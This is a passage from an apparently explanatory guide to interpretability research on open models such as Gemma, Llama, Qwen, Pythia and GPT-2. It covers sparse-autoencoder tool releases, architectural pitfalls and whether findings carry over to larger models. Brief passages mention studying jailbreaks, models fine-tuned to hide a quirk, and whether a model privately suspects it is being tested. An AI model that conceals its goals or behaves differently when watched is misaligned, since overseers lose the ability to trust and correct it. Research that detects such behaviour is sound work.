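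Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating the preference training reduced the harmful replies by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs instead reduced the harmful replies by 78%. At this scale, the activation method worked better than both a gradient-based method and ratings by a language model, but the other two did better when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs. Once built, the activation method cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the ratings.

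Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had much less success with supervised fine-tuning. They added a small set of weights to Olmo 3 7B and trained them on about 25,000 examples, or 1% of the original fine-tuning data. They tried to remove seven behaviours, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and retrained. Only refusal fell clearly more than when they removed examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-scoring 10% didn't make the model use such phrases any less.

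The same methods did better when the researchers knew which data was bad. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on the mixture made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove:

| Method | Share of risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
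| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Ratings by a language model | 97.3% | 0% |

Filtering with EK-FAC removed nearly as many risky examples as filtering with the probe, but the model trained on the remaining data gave over four times as many harmful answers. A method that identifies the right category of data has therefore not necessarily found the examples that most influence the behaviour.

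Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning mostly brings out behaviours the model had already learned in mid-training, which included instructions and reasoning. Consistent with this, training only on coding problems produced every behaviour except refusal, at least to some degree. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint before mid-training, particularly for validating users' feelings. Researchers who search only the data from the stage where a behaviour becomes visible may therefore miss its source.

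## Working on Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Many interpretability researchers use Gemma, Llama and Qwen models even though the developers haven't released the pretraining data, largely because these models have abilities worth explaining. Pythia 12B does no better than guessing on MMLU's exam questions. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), even the smallest Gemma 4 model scores 60.0% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of that test, and 37.5% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for strong school students. Gemma 4 31B scores 89.2% on AIME, compared with 20.8% for Gemma 3 27B.

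The three families also include chat models that refuse harmful requests and hold long conversations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announces a set of interpretability tools and suggests using them to study refusals, jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) and whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal state. Researchers can study much of this in Olmo 3 too, but it has fewer ready-made tools.

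### What the developers leave out

The releases also typically lack checkpoints from the middle of pretraining, so researchers can study a finished induction head in Gemma but can't see when it formed. Google describes Gemma 4's pretraining data in one sentence, which mentions web documents, code, images and audio up to January 2025. Google also says it filtered the data to remove benchmark questions and reduce recitation.

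The published training recipe is often incomplete as well. One important detail is whether the developer used distillation, which means training a model to match another model's predictions. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B and training the smaller models partly on the predictions of larger Llama models. A mechanism that appears in both the 3B and 8B models is therefore weaker evidence of a general pattern than one that appears in two unrelated models. Google used distillation for Gemma 3 but describes Gemma 4's pretraining only as "similar", so readers can't tell whether it used distillation again.

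### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Google's main contribution to interpretability research on Gemma is its collection of sparse autoencoders. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At each layer, it provides autoencoders for the attention heads' combined output, the MLP block's output and the residual stream, in two sizes for each. The two models have 26 and 42 layers, so this makes 408 autoencoders. The release also includes extra sizes at some layers, and autoencoders for three layers each of the 27B base model and the 9B chat model. Counting versions with different levels of sparsity, the total is over 2,000.

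Training the Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. Any university group can download the trained autoencoders, which few could have produced themselves.

The usual training formula for sparse autoencoders penalises large feature values as well as large numbers of active features. Lieberum and colleagues penalised only the number:

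‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Each feature has a learned threshold. Values below it become zero and values above it stay the same, so the penalty doesn't shrink the values of active features.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to the base and chat versions of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind says the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total.

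| Tool | Coverage | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Three places in every layer, with about 16,000 or 262,000 features, and up to a million at four layers | Finding features connected to a behaviour |
| Transcoders | The MLP block in every layer | Tracing circuits |
| Crosscoders | Four layers analysed together | Finding features spread over several layers |
| Cross-layer transcoders | All layers of the 270M and 1B models | Tracing circuits with fewer features |

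Transcoders suit circuit research because they replace the nonlinear MLP block with a sum of features. If a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on a later one is linear and much easier to calculate. Many of the released transcoders also have a skip connection, which handles the linear part of the MLP block's computation and leaves the features to represent the rest.

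For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues started from the base models' autoencoders and trained them further on the chat models' replies. This lets researchers compare features before and after post-training without matching two unrelated sets.

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream autoencoders with 262,000 features for most studies of behaviour. For circuits, it suggests the smaller transcoders, because the computation needed for the analysis grows quickly. It also says that Google's interpretability team has made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure an autoencoder's quality. One common test replaces a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measures how much the model's predictions get worse. Errors in the residual stream worsen predictions more than errors in a single block's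 output, probably because all later layers depend on the residual stream.

### Autoencoders for Llama and Qwen

The closest equivalent for Llama is *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), in which academic researchers trained 256 autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B so that other groups would not have to train their own. The set covers 32 layers, with four places in each layer and two sizes at each place. One of the four places has a transcoder instead of an ordinary autoencoder. The researchers used a public dataset and cut every document to 1,024 tokens, so anyone studying long conversations should first check that the autoencoders still reconstruct activations accurately past that length.

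Alibaba's Qwen team released its own set of sparse autoencoders in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The set covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. Six are base models, and the other, Qwen3.5 27B, is a chat model. Each of the 272 layers has two autoencoders, for a total of 544. All of them work on the residual stream, so they don't separate the contributions of attention heads and MLP blocks. They keep only the 50 or 100 strongest features at each token.

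In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the active features, found a strong one for Chinese text, and changed the residual stream as follows:

new *h* = *h* + α*d*

Here *d* is the feature's direction, and a negative α suppresses the feature. With the feature suppressed, the model answered in English. This is a single chosen example, but it shows how a researcher can notice a behaviour and then test a possible cause.

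The Qwen team had to discard some extremely large activations, which were most common in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, particularly at the first token. A researcher who averages activations over a whole prompt should probably leave that token out, because it may dominate the average.

### The newest models have fewer tools

Gemma 4 appears to be the newest Gemma generation. Google's December 2026 model for predicting how cells respond to drugs is built on it, according to *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026). *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a study of Gemma 4's refusals of dangerous biology questions, had to train its own autoencoder because Google hadn't released a Gemma Scope for the model at the time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) also trained its own for Gemma 4, on one layer and only at positions that represent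 parts of an image.

Training a single autoencoder can take little hardware. *BioRefusalAudit* trained one for Gemma 2 on a graphics processor with 4 gigabytes of memory. Its training text was all biology, with only about 222 samples on hazardous subjects, while each Gemma Scope autoencoder trained on at least 4 billion tokens of general text. A small autoencoder like this may help with one narrow question, but it is a poor guide to everything the model represents.

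Researchers who study Qwen are better off because Qwen-Scope includes Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 was the only Qwen generation in the June 2026 ranking of leading open-weight models in the Gemma 4 report, but the ranked model has 397 billion parameters and the largest model Qwen-Scope covers has 35 billion. The ranking included no Llama models. Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, but much Llama research still uses models from 2024. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, along with Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, all of which have public transcoders. It found that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", so some of these transcoders may add less than the resources they require would suggest.

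### How the architecture changes the analysis

Most of the standard methods were developed on GPT-2 small, and several of their assumptions don't hold for newer models.

**Shared keys and values.** Each attention head in GPT-2 has its own queries, keys and values, but in grouped-query attention several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer but only eight sets, so patching one key affects four heads, even if they have different roles. Researchers can still isolate a single head by patching its output.

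Gemma 4 shares keys and values more extensively. In the global attention layers of its larger models, the same vector serves as both key and value, so changing it alters both where heads attend and what they copy. In the two smallest models, 20 of 35 layers and 18 of 42 layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers. If a researcher patches the vector at "Poland" just before one of these layers, the layer's heads will still read keys and values computed before the patch. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that those heads don't use the information at that token.

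**Rotary positions.** GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector at the start, so the residual stream contains the token's position from the first layer. Gemma, Llama and Qwen instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. For a query *q* at position *m* and a key *k* at position *n*, the attention score is

(*R_m q*) · (*R_n k*) = *q* · (*R_(n−m) k*)

where *R_m* is the rotation for position *m*. The score depends on the distance between the tokens, not on where they are in the text. A researcher can therefore no longer make one table from the weights showing which tokens attend to which, as Elhage and colleagues did for their small models, because each distance needs a different table. Gemma 4's global layers apply the rotation to only a quarter of each vector, so the rest can match content at any distance.

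Like Olmo 3, Gemma 3 and 4 use sliding-window attention in most layers, so those layers attend only to recent tokens. Most Gemma 4 models have five of these local layers for every global one. Information from an instruction early in a long conversation can reach the end through a global layer, or in several short steps through local layers. An attention map for a single layer can miss the second route.

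**Gated MLPs.** In GPT-2, a neuron's activation comes from one weighted sum of its inputs, passed through a nonlinear function φ. Newer models multiply two sums:

GPT-2 neuron = φ(*w* · *x*)

gated neuron = φ(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

The second factor can be negative, so the same neuron can raise a token's logit in one text and lower it in another. A list of the texts with the highest activations shows only one of these effects. Gating may also make transcoders less accurate. Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders in Gemma 2 damaged the model's predictions more than autoencoders on the same blocks did. An earlier study of GPT-2 small had found the opposite, and they listed gated MLPs as one possible reason for the difference.

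**Extra token tables.** The two smallest Gemma 4 models look up each token again in an embedding table at every layer, which can add information about the token's identity partway through the network. Deleting that information from the residual stream at layer 5 therefore doesn't keep it out of layer 6.

**Mixture of experts.** Some Gemma 4 and Qwen models, like OLMoE, use a mixture of experts, in which a small router selects the experts that process each token. The Gemma 4 version has 26 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion per token. Patching an activation can change which experts the router selects later, so an effect may come from the patched information or from different experts running. Researchers can separate these causes by repeating the patch with the router's original selections held fixed.

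Gemma 4 and Qwen3 have thinking modes, in which they write out reasoning before they answer. Once the reasoning contains "so the capital is Warsaw", the model may only need to copy the answer, and patching at that point reveals little about how the model found it. A researcher also has to study the earlier text. The model usually samples that text at random, so one prompt can lead to several lines of reasoning, and the researcher needs many samples to know which parts matter.

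### Do the tools help anyone predict behaviour?

Gemma 3 27B has some of the best interpretability tools of any open-weight model, which makes it a good model for testing whether such tools are useful. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 8B, using unexpected behaviour the models showed on ordinary prompts.

In one case, Gemma explained a program containing the function randomNum(max, min) and wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When an AI investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names were an important cause.

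Karvonen and colleagues collected 1,294 claims for Gemma and 1,497 for Qwen, each stating that a particular edit to the prompt would change a behaviour. In the true claims, the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and in the false ones by at most 15. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also use one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, sparse autoencoders, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.

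None of the tools helped. The table gives the AUC for each predictor on the Gemma claims.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The tools didn't help with Qwen either. Allowing more tool calls or showing more token positions made no real difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts.

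The main problem seems to be that the tools show which concepts are present but not which ones cause the behaviour. For true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link only 0.6% of the time. They also tended to make the predictor answer that an edit wouldn't matter, which raised accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowered it on true claims from 73% to 63%.

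In one example, Gemma had to request information about a Twitch streamer and filled in the name "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect.

The same kinds of tools have done well on models that researchers fine-tuned to hide a quirk. In those models, the tool can reveal a concept that isn't in the prompt, which is an obvious clue. Here, the cause was in the prompt, so the predictor could read it without a tool.

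The result is strong evidence against using these tools to predict the effects of prompt edits, but they aren't needed for that, since anyone with the model can make the edit and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the failure is still a bad sign for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. That seems reasonable, although a tool that is bad at identifying causes in a prompt could still be good at detecting a suspicion the model never mentions. The test excluded activation patching and steering because intervening on the model would come close to running the experiment whose result was supposed to be predicted. The test therefore provides no evidence about the methods that interpretability researchers normally use to establish causes.

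### The risk of studying one family

Even a careful experiment can give misleading results if it uses only one model family. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math 7B on mathematics problems. Its score on a standard test rose by about 29 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers and by about 21 when they rewarded answers at random. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models generally gained little or nothing from such meaningless rewards.

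The random rewards contained no information about mathematics, so they probably brought out something Qwen had already learned. Shao and colleagues suggest this was reasoning in code, which Qwen did more often as training went on. Some of the test questions may also have been in Qwen's original training data, the problem Ai2 tried to avoid with RL-Zero. Without access to that data, outside researchers can't easily tell how much each factor contributed.

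An interpretability researcher could compare Qwen's activations before and after reinforcement learning, find real differences, and present them as the mechanism by which the training teaches reasoning. But the differences might only show how Qwen became more likely to use a behavior it already had. Repeating the experiment on Llama or OLMo would quickly expose the problem.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, compared 12 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by asking them how many times a letter appears in a word. The models did little better than chance with three possible answers. Gemma and Qwen mostly answered "1", while Llama spread its answers fairly evenly. Despite this difference, probes could read the correct count from the activations in all three families, and the last layers tended to lower the probability of that count.

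The agreement across the three model families makes the finding much more convincing than a result from Qwen alone. However, for the patching experiments, Datta and colleagues kept only prompts where the model already leaned towards the correct count, so those results are less informative about the cases where it failed. The three families may also have learned from much of the same web text, which could explain some of the agreement.

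## Testing whether a finding holds in larger models

Head 9.9 copies names in GPT-2 small, but that is no reason to expect head 9.9 in Llama 3.1 8B to do the same. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the same function can appear in differently numbered heads even across two training runs of one model. Researchers testing whether a mechanism recurs therefore first have to decide what would count as finding it again.

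### Five ways to match

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott lists five ways components of two models can correspond, using induction heads as the example.

| Kind of correspondence | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Both models have heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it |
| Position | The heads are in the middle layers of both models |
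| Development | The heads form after about 2 billion training tokens in both |
| Relation | In both, the heads depend on a previous token head in an earlier layer |
| Configuration | The heads' weights occupy the same region of the space of possible weights |

Trott considers function the minimum, and probably the only strict requirement. The other four make a match more convincing.

He tested development and position on a very simple component, the one-back head, which attends from each token to the one before it. For head *h* and a sentence of *n* tokens, the score is the average attention to the preceding token:

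one-back score = (1 / (*n* − 1)) Σ_i *A^h*_(*i*, *i*−1), for *i* from 2 to *n*

The study used sentences from ten English stories and models trained from nine random seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14M to 410M parameters. At every size, one-back heads appeared around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation in each model's highest score. The heads' position was less consistent. They formed in layer 3 in some 14M runs and layer 4 in others, and across sizes they tended only weakly towards the middle layers.

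Larger models developed one-back heads earlier and reached higher scores. The measure may exaggerate these differences because it takes the highest-scoring head in each model, and the 410M model has 384 heads while the 70M model has 48. The timing is also approximate, since only about four of the 16 checkpoints came after step 1,000. Trott measured only attention, so the experiment doesn't establish what function these heads serve.

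### Facts against contradicting prompts

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall the fact and answer "Apple", or copy from the prompt and answer "Google". Across 10,000 such prompts, it preferred the copied word 96% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, they applied the logit lens to each head's output and compared the logits for the two answers. Heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10 were among those that favored the copied word most strongly. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 had the opposite effect and accounted for about 70% of the total effect against the copied word. All six belong to the circuit for indirect object identification and have similar roles there. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, for example, attend to "Google" and lower its logit, but do little to raise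 the logit of "Apple".

Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention that these two heads pay to "Google" by five, which raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia 6.9B, the same change to heads 17.28, 20.18 and 21.8 raised it from 30% to 50%. The two models differ greatly in size and somewhat in architecture, so the finding seemed likely to hold in other models.

In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues repeated the original work and found an error in the data. A fact can compete with the prompt only if the model has learned it. According to the original paper, the data contained only prompts that the model completed correctly without the contradicting sentence. This was true of 9,137 of the 10,000 prompts for Pythia but only 5,179 of the 10,000 for GPT-2 small. After correcting the data, they still found the same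 heads in each model, and boosting the two heads in GPT-2 small raised its share of factual answers from 5% to 46%.

The results differed in Llama 3.1 8B, where only one head, 27.20, clearly favoured the copied word, and the effect opposing that word was spread across many heads. Turning off head 27.20 had little effect, as did multiplying the attention of the two strongest opposing heads, 28.15 and 31.14, by five. Factual answers rose only from 15% to 22%.

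Llama may spread this job over more heads, or the logit lens may have failed to find the right ones. About half of the final logits for both answers appeared only in Llama's last layer, which suggests that the lens was missing something. Size is an unlikely explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B is barely larger than Pythia 6.9B. The two models differ much more in architecture and training data.

The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with other words, and in another test replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"). These are the results for GPT-2 small, as a share of the replies that gave either of the two answers:

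| Prompt | Factual answers | Factual answers with heads 10.7 and 11.10 boosted |
|---|---|---|
| "Review" | 1.9% | 30.8% |
| "Redefine" | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| "Validate" | 6.3% | 50.2% |
| "Redefine", followed by a question | 49.8% | 94.0% |

Asking a question therefore had about the same effect as boosting the heads. The 94% is less impressive than it looks, because about 1,400 of the 4,329 replies gave neither answer. Those replies support the original account of these heads, since suppressing "Google" doesn't supply "Apple".

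Over half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers, and most of these asked which company makes a product. Names such as "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007" contain the answer, so the model might not need to recall anything. When Dotsinski and colleagues split GPT-2 small's results by topic, boosting the heads made factual answers the majority only for vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. For every other topic, the model still mostly copied. The headline figure of 50% therefore depends on the mix of prompts, even within GPT-2 small.

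### Which heads learn from examples in a prompt

Sometimes a mechanism exists in models of every size, but its importance changes with size. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson and colleagues, argues that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning in both small and large models. The weights of the large models were too complicated to analyse, so the researchers identified induction heads there by what the heads did.

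Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, which summarize the task shown in a prompt's examples. They used 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To score a head as a function vector head, they did the following:

1. Give the model prompts with ten worked examples of a task, and average the head's output over them.
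2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. Run the shuffled prompts again with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by function vector score had no overlap with the top 2% of induction heads. But a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of all heads, so ablating the strongest induction heads also removes some of the function vector mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated each ablation while leaving the top heads of the other kind intact.

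In models with more than 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy on new examples about as little as ablating random heads did. Ablating function vector heads reduced it sharply, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the 70M model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally. A researcher who had studied only that model would have greatly overestimated the role of induction heads in how larger models learn a task from examples.

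The result doesn't directly contradict Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much earlier text helps a model predict later text. On that measure, ablating induction heads hurt models above 345 million parameters more than ablating function vector heads did, although the gap shrank as the models got larger. Researchers had been using one name for two different abilities, using earlier text to predict later text better and learning a task from ten examples.

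The trend with size also has a weakness, because function vector scores themselves showed no clear trend. They were highest in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, which have unusually large heads for models of their size, and very low in Llama 2. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that head size may matter, and in Pythia it doesn't rise steadily with parameter count.

### An ability that small models lack

Sometimes there is no small-model result to compare with because the small model can't do the task. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, an early attempt to apply circuit methods to a large model, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B picks the letter of the right answer on MMLU. Chinchilla 70B scored 68%, but the 7B version scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The 7B model did slightly better when scored on the text of the answers instead, so it knew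 some of the material but couldn't turn an answer into a letter.

The existing tools worked. 32 of the more than 5,000 attention heads and 13 of the 80 MLP blocks accounted for 80% of the direct positive effects on the correct letter. Patching these 45 components together reproduced most of the model's performance. Some heads attended from the end of the prompt directly to the correct letter.

Explaining those heads was harder. Lieberum and colleagues found that three dimensions of the heads' queries and keys were enough for the heads to perform their task, and guessed that these dimensions represented an item's place in a list. If so, the heads should handle other labels equally well. When random capital letters replaced A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The dimensions seem to represent something about lists in general and something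 specific to A, B, C and D.

So the methods worked on Chinchilla, which is more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, but the explanation was incomplete even for that model. It is also unclear whether a model needs to be large to answer multiple-choice questions. Lieberum and colleagues think the ability appeared so late because such questions are rare in the training data, and that a small model trained on more of them might learn it.

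### When a measure changes its meaning

Comparing models also assumes that a measure means the same thing in each one. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann tested this assumption in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, using four measures of how far a model shares its internal representations between languages. They applied them to 21 base models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. As an outside check, they fine-tuned each model on English examples and tested it in other languages.

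One measure, λ, keeps only the directions in which the vectors vary most, then counts the tokens that resemble another language's tokens more than their own language's. XGLM 4.5B, a multilingual model, scored 0.03 on λ, the same as OPT 6.7B, which trained mostly on English. Yet XGLM did much better in the other languages (0.55 against 0.41). A second measure, interlingual local overlap (ILO), is based on how many of each token's five nearest neighbours come from other languages. XGLM scored 0.44 on ILO and OPT scored 0.15.

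λ peaked in Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models because two directions contained 98% of the variation in the vectors at those layers. These two directions held almost no information about which language a token came from, but probes could read the language from the directions the method discarded with 96–99% accuracy. The high λ therefore came from the method discarding the differences between languages, and was not evidence that the model lacked them.

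Two measures correlated strongly with performance in other languages, ILO at 0.90 and a neuron-by-neuron comparison at 0.84. Both correlations remained after adjustment for model size. The performance scores were then shuffled 10,000 times within each model family. If a correlation comes entirely from differences between families, shuffled scores will often produce one just as strong. The ILO correlation passed this test (*p* = 0.014), but the neuron comparison did not (*p* = 0.40). A study with one model per family could not have revealed this difference. The 21 models in this study come from only five families, so they provide far less evidence than 21 independent observations would.

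### What has carried over

Some findings have also held in larger models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for simple tasks kept the same overall algorithm across Pythia sizes, although individual attention heads changed roles. Dotsinski and colleagues found that attention blocks contributed more than MLP blocks to the competition between facts and prompts in both GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. Other findings are about how models change with size, such as that influential training examples become more abstract in larger models.

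So far, descriptions of function and timing have carried over to larger models better than lists of heads or percentages. The evidence is uneven, though. Much of it comes from Pythia, and checking whether a mechanism recurs across models trained on the same text is a fairly easy test.

### Does attention design matter more than size?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that researchers worry too much about size. The paper compares Pythia, in which every attention head has its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5, in which groups of heads share them. For each model and task, it ablates the most important head, then the next, and counts how many it takes to destroy 80% of the performance. The factual questions in this table are ones that every model in the family could answer:

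| Model | Indirect object identification | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | Over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Qwen2.5's circuits look far more concentrated at every size, which Venkatesh attributes to the shared keys and values. If that is right, many large modern models should be easier to study than people expect.

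The design can't support that conclusion. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and that a proper test would need matched models. The prompts differed too. For factual recall, Pythia completed sentences while Qwen2.5 answered questions. A similar change raised GPT-2 small's share of factual answers from 5% to 50% in Dotsinski and colleagues' experiment.

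The counts may not be comparable either. Qwen2.5 1.5B has 12 heads per layer but only two sets of values, each shared by six heads. The ablations appear to set values to zero, so one ablation would disable six heads in this model but only one in Pythia. A fairer comparison would remove the outputs of individual heads, or of equal-sized groups of heads, in both families.

Some of the Qwen2.5 results also have a simpler possible explanation. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the critical head for both indirect object identification and factual recall is in the first layer. Removing it may corrupt the input to all later layers and make the model fail at nearly any task. Venkatesh ablated other heads as a control, which did little harm, but that doesn't rule out general damage from ablating the first-layer head. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after ablating that head would test for such damage.

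The paper also reports a sudden change in factual recall between Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B. But the text gives eight as the number of ablations needed to break the 0.5B model, while the results table gives one. Three sizes are also too few to distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. Size made a large difference within Pythia, where the number of ablations needed on the facts each model knew fell from 135 at 160M to 36 at 1.4B and 4 at 6.9B.

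Llama 3.1 8B shows that sharing keys and values doesn't guarantee a simple circuit. Its heads share keys and values in groups of four, yet the competition between facts and prompts was less concentrated there than in Pythia 6.9B. This doesn't refute Venkatesh, because the task and the intervention were different. Training two small models on the same text, one with sharing and one without, would be a much better test.

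### Separating size from everything else

Most of these studies changed several things at once. A researcher can do better by making a separate comparison for each possible cause:

| Possible cause of a difference | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Chance | Several seeds of the original model |
| Size | Several sizes from one suite, at more than one checkpoint |
| Training data | Models with the same size and architecture but different text |
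| Architecture | Models with the same size and text but different architectures |
| Family as a whole | Models of similar size from different developers |
| Prompt | The same models with other wordings, formats and topics |
| Ability | Prompts that every model gets right, and separately the ones each model gets right |

The claim has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that an ablation or a patch supports a claim about that intervention on the prompts tested, but doesn't show that the chosen components are the only ones that could produce the behaviour, or that they will matter on new kinds of prompt. For the competition between facts and prompts, a testable claim might be that multiplying attention to the copied word by five, in the three heads that most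 suppress that word, raises the share of factual answers by at least 20 percentage points. This rule for choosing heads can be applied to any model. The researcher should choose the heads and the multiplier on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another.

The researcher next tests each model without the contradicting sentence and keeps the prompts it completes correctly, because a model that can't name the iPhone's developer can't show competition between that fact and the contradiction. Using only the prompts that all the models complete correctly makes the comparison fair but favours easy facts, so the results on each model's own set of prompts are worth reporting too.

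Researchers then need to run the original model with several seeds and kinds of prompt to measure how much the result varies at a fixed size. That variation can be large. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied addition in Gemma 2 2B with numbers of one to eight digits. Ranking the model's connections by importance gave roughly five groups of circuits, depending on the lengths of the two numbers. Swapping the order of a longer and a shorter number sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A researcher who tests a small model on short sums and a large one on long sums could therefore easily mistake the effect of the prompt for an effect of size.

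Comparing sizes makes sense only after that. If the effect of boosting the heads shrinks steadily from Pythia 410M to 6.9B, at several checkpoints and with every type of prompt, a plausible cause is size or something that changes with it in Pythia. If all the Pythia models show the effect and OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B don't, the cause is more likely to be the data or the architecture. Each family should count as roughly one observation, however many of its sizes the researcher tests.

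When a result is negative, a researcher also needs to check whether the method can find anything in the new model. In Llama, the researcher could patch each head's output instead of relying on the logit lens, after first confirming that patching identifies a mechanism already known to be there, such as an induction head. All of this takes modest computing time. Dotsinski and colleagues ran their experiments on three models, including the failed attempts, in about 100 hours on a single graphics processor.

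## Choosing a model for a study

A researcher who starts with GPT-2 small must later check whether the result holds in larger models. Starting with a current model avoids some of that work, but the experiments are slower and the model is harder to analyze. Interpretability researchers disagree about which to start with.

### The case for small models

When Neel Nanda released his toy language models, which have one to four layers, he argued that researchers make progress quickly on models this small because there is little room for complexity between input and output. He accepted the objection that the real goal is to understand large models, but hoped that toy models would reveal circuits that also occur in large ones, as they had with induction heads.

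GPT-2 small is also useful because many people have studied it. Someone learning activation patching can try to reproduce a published result, and if their number is very different, their code probably has a bug.

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, gives another reason in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*. Future AI systems may look very different from current ones, so Gao wants knowledge that will outlast today's models. For example, a GPT-1 that researchers fully understood could teach them how to build an equally interpretable GPT-2. A commenter on the post doubts that anyone can fully understand a model, because no person could hold all the detail in mind. The commenter adds that self-repair and negative heads, both found in the GPT-2 small circuit, make even partial understanding hard.

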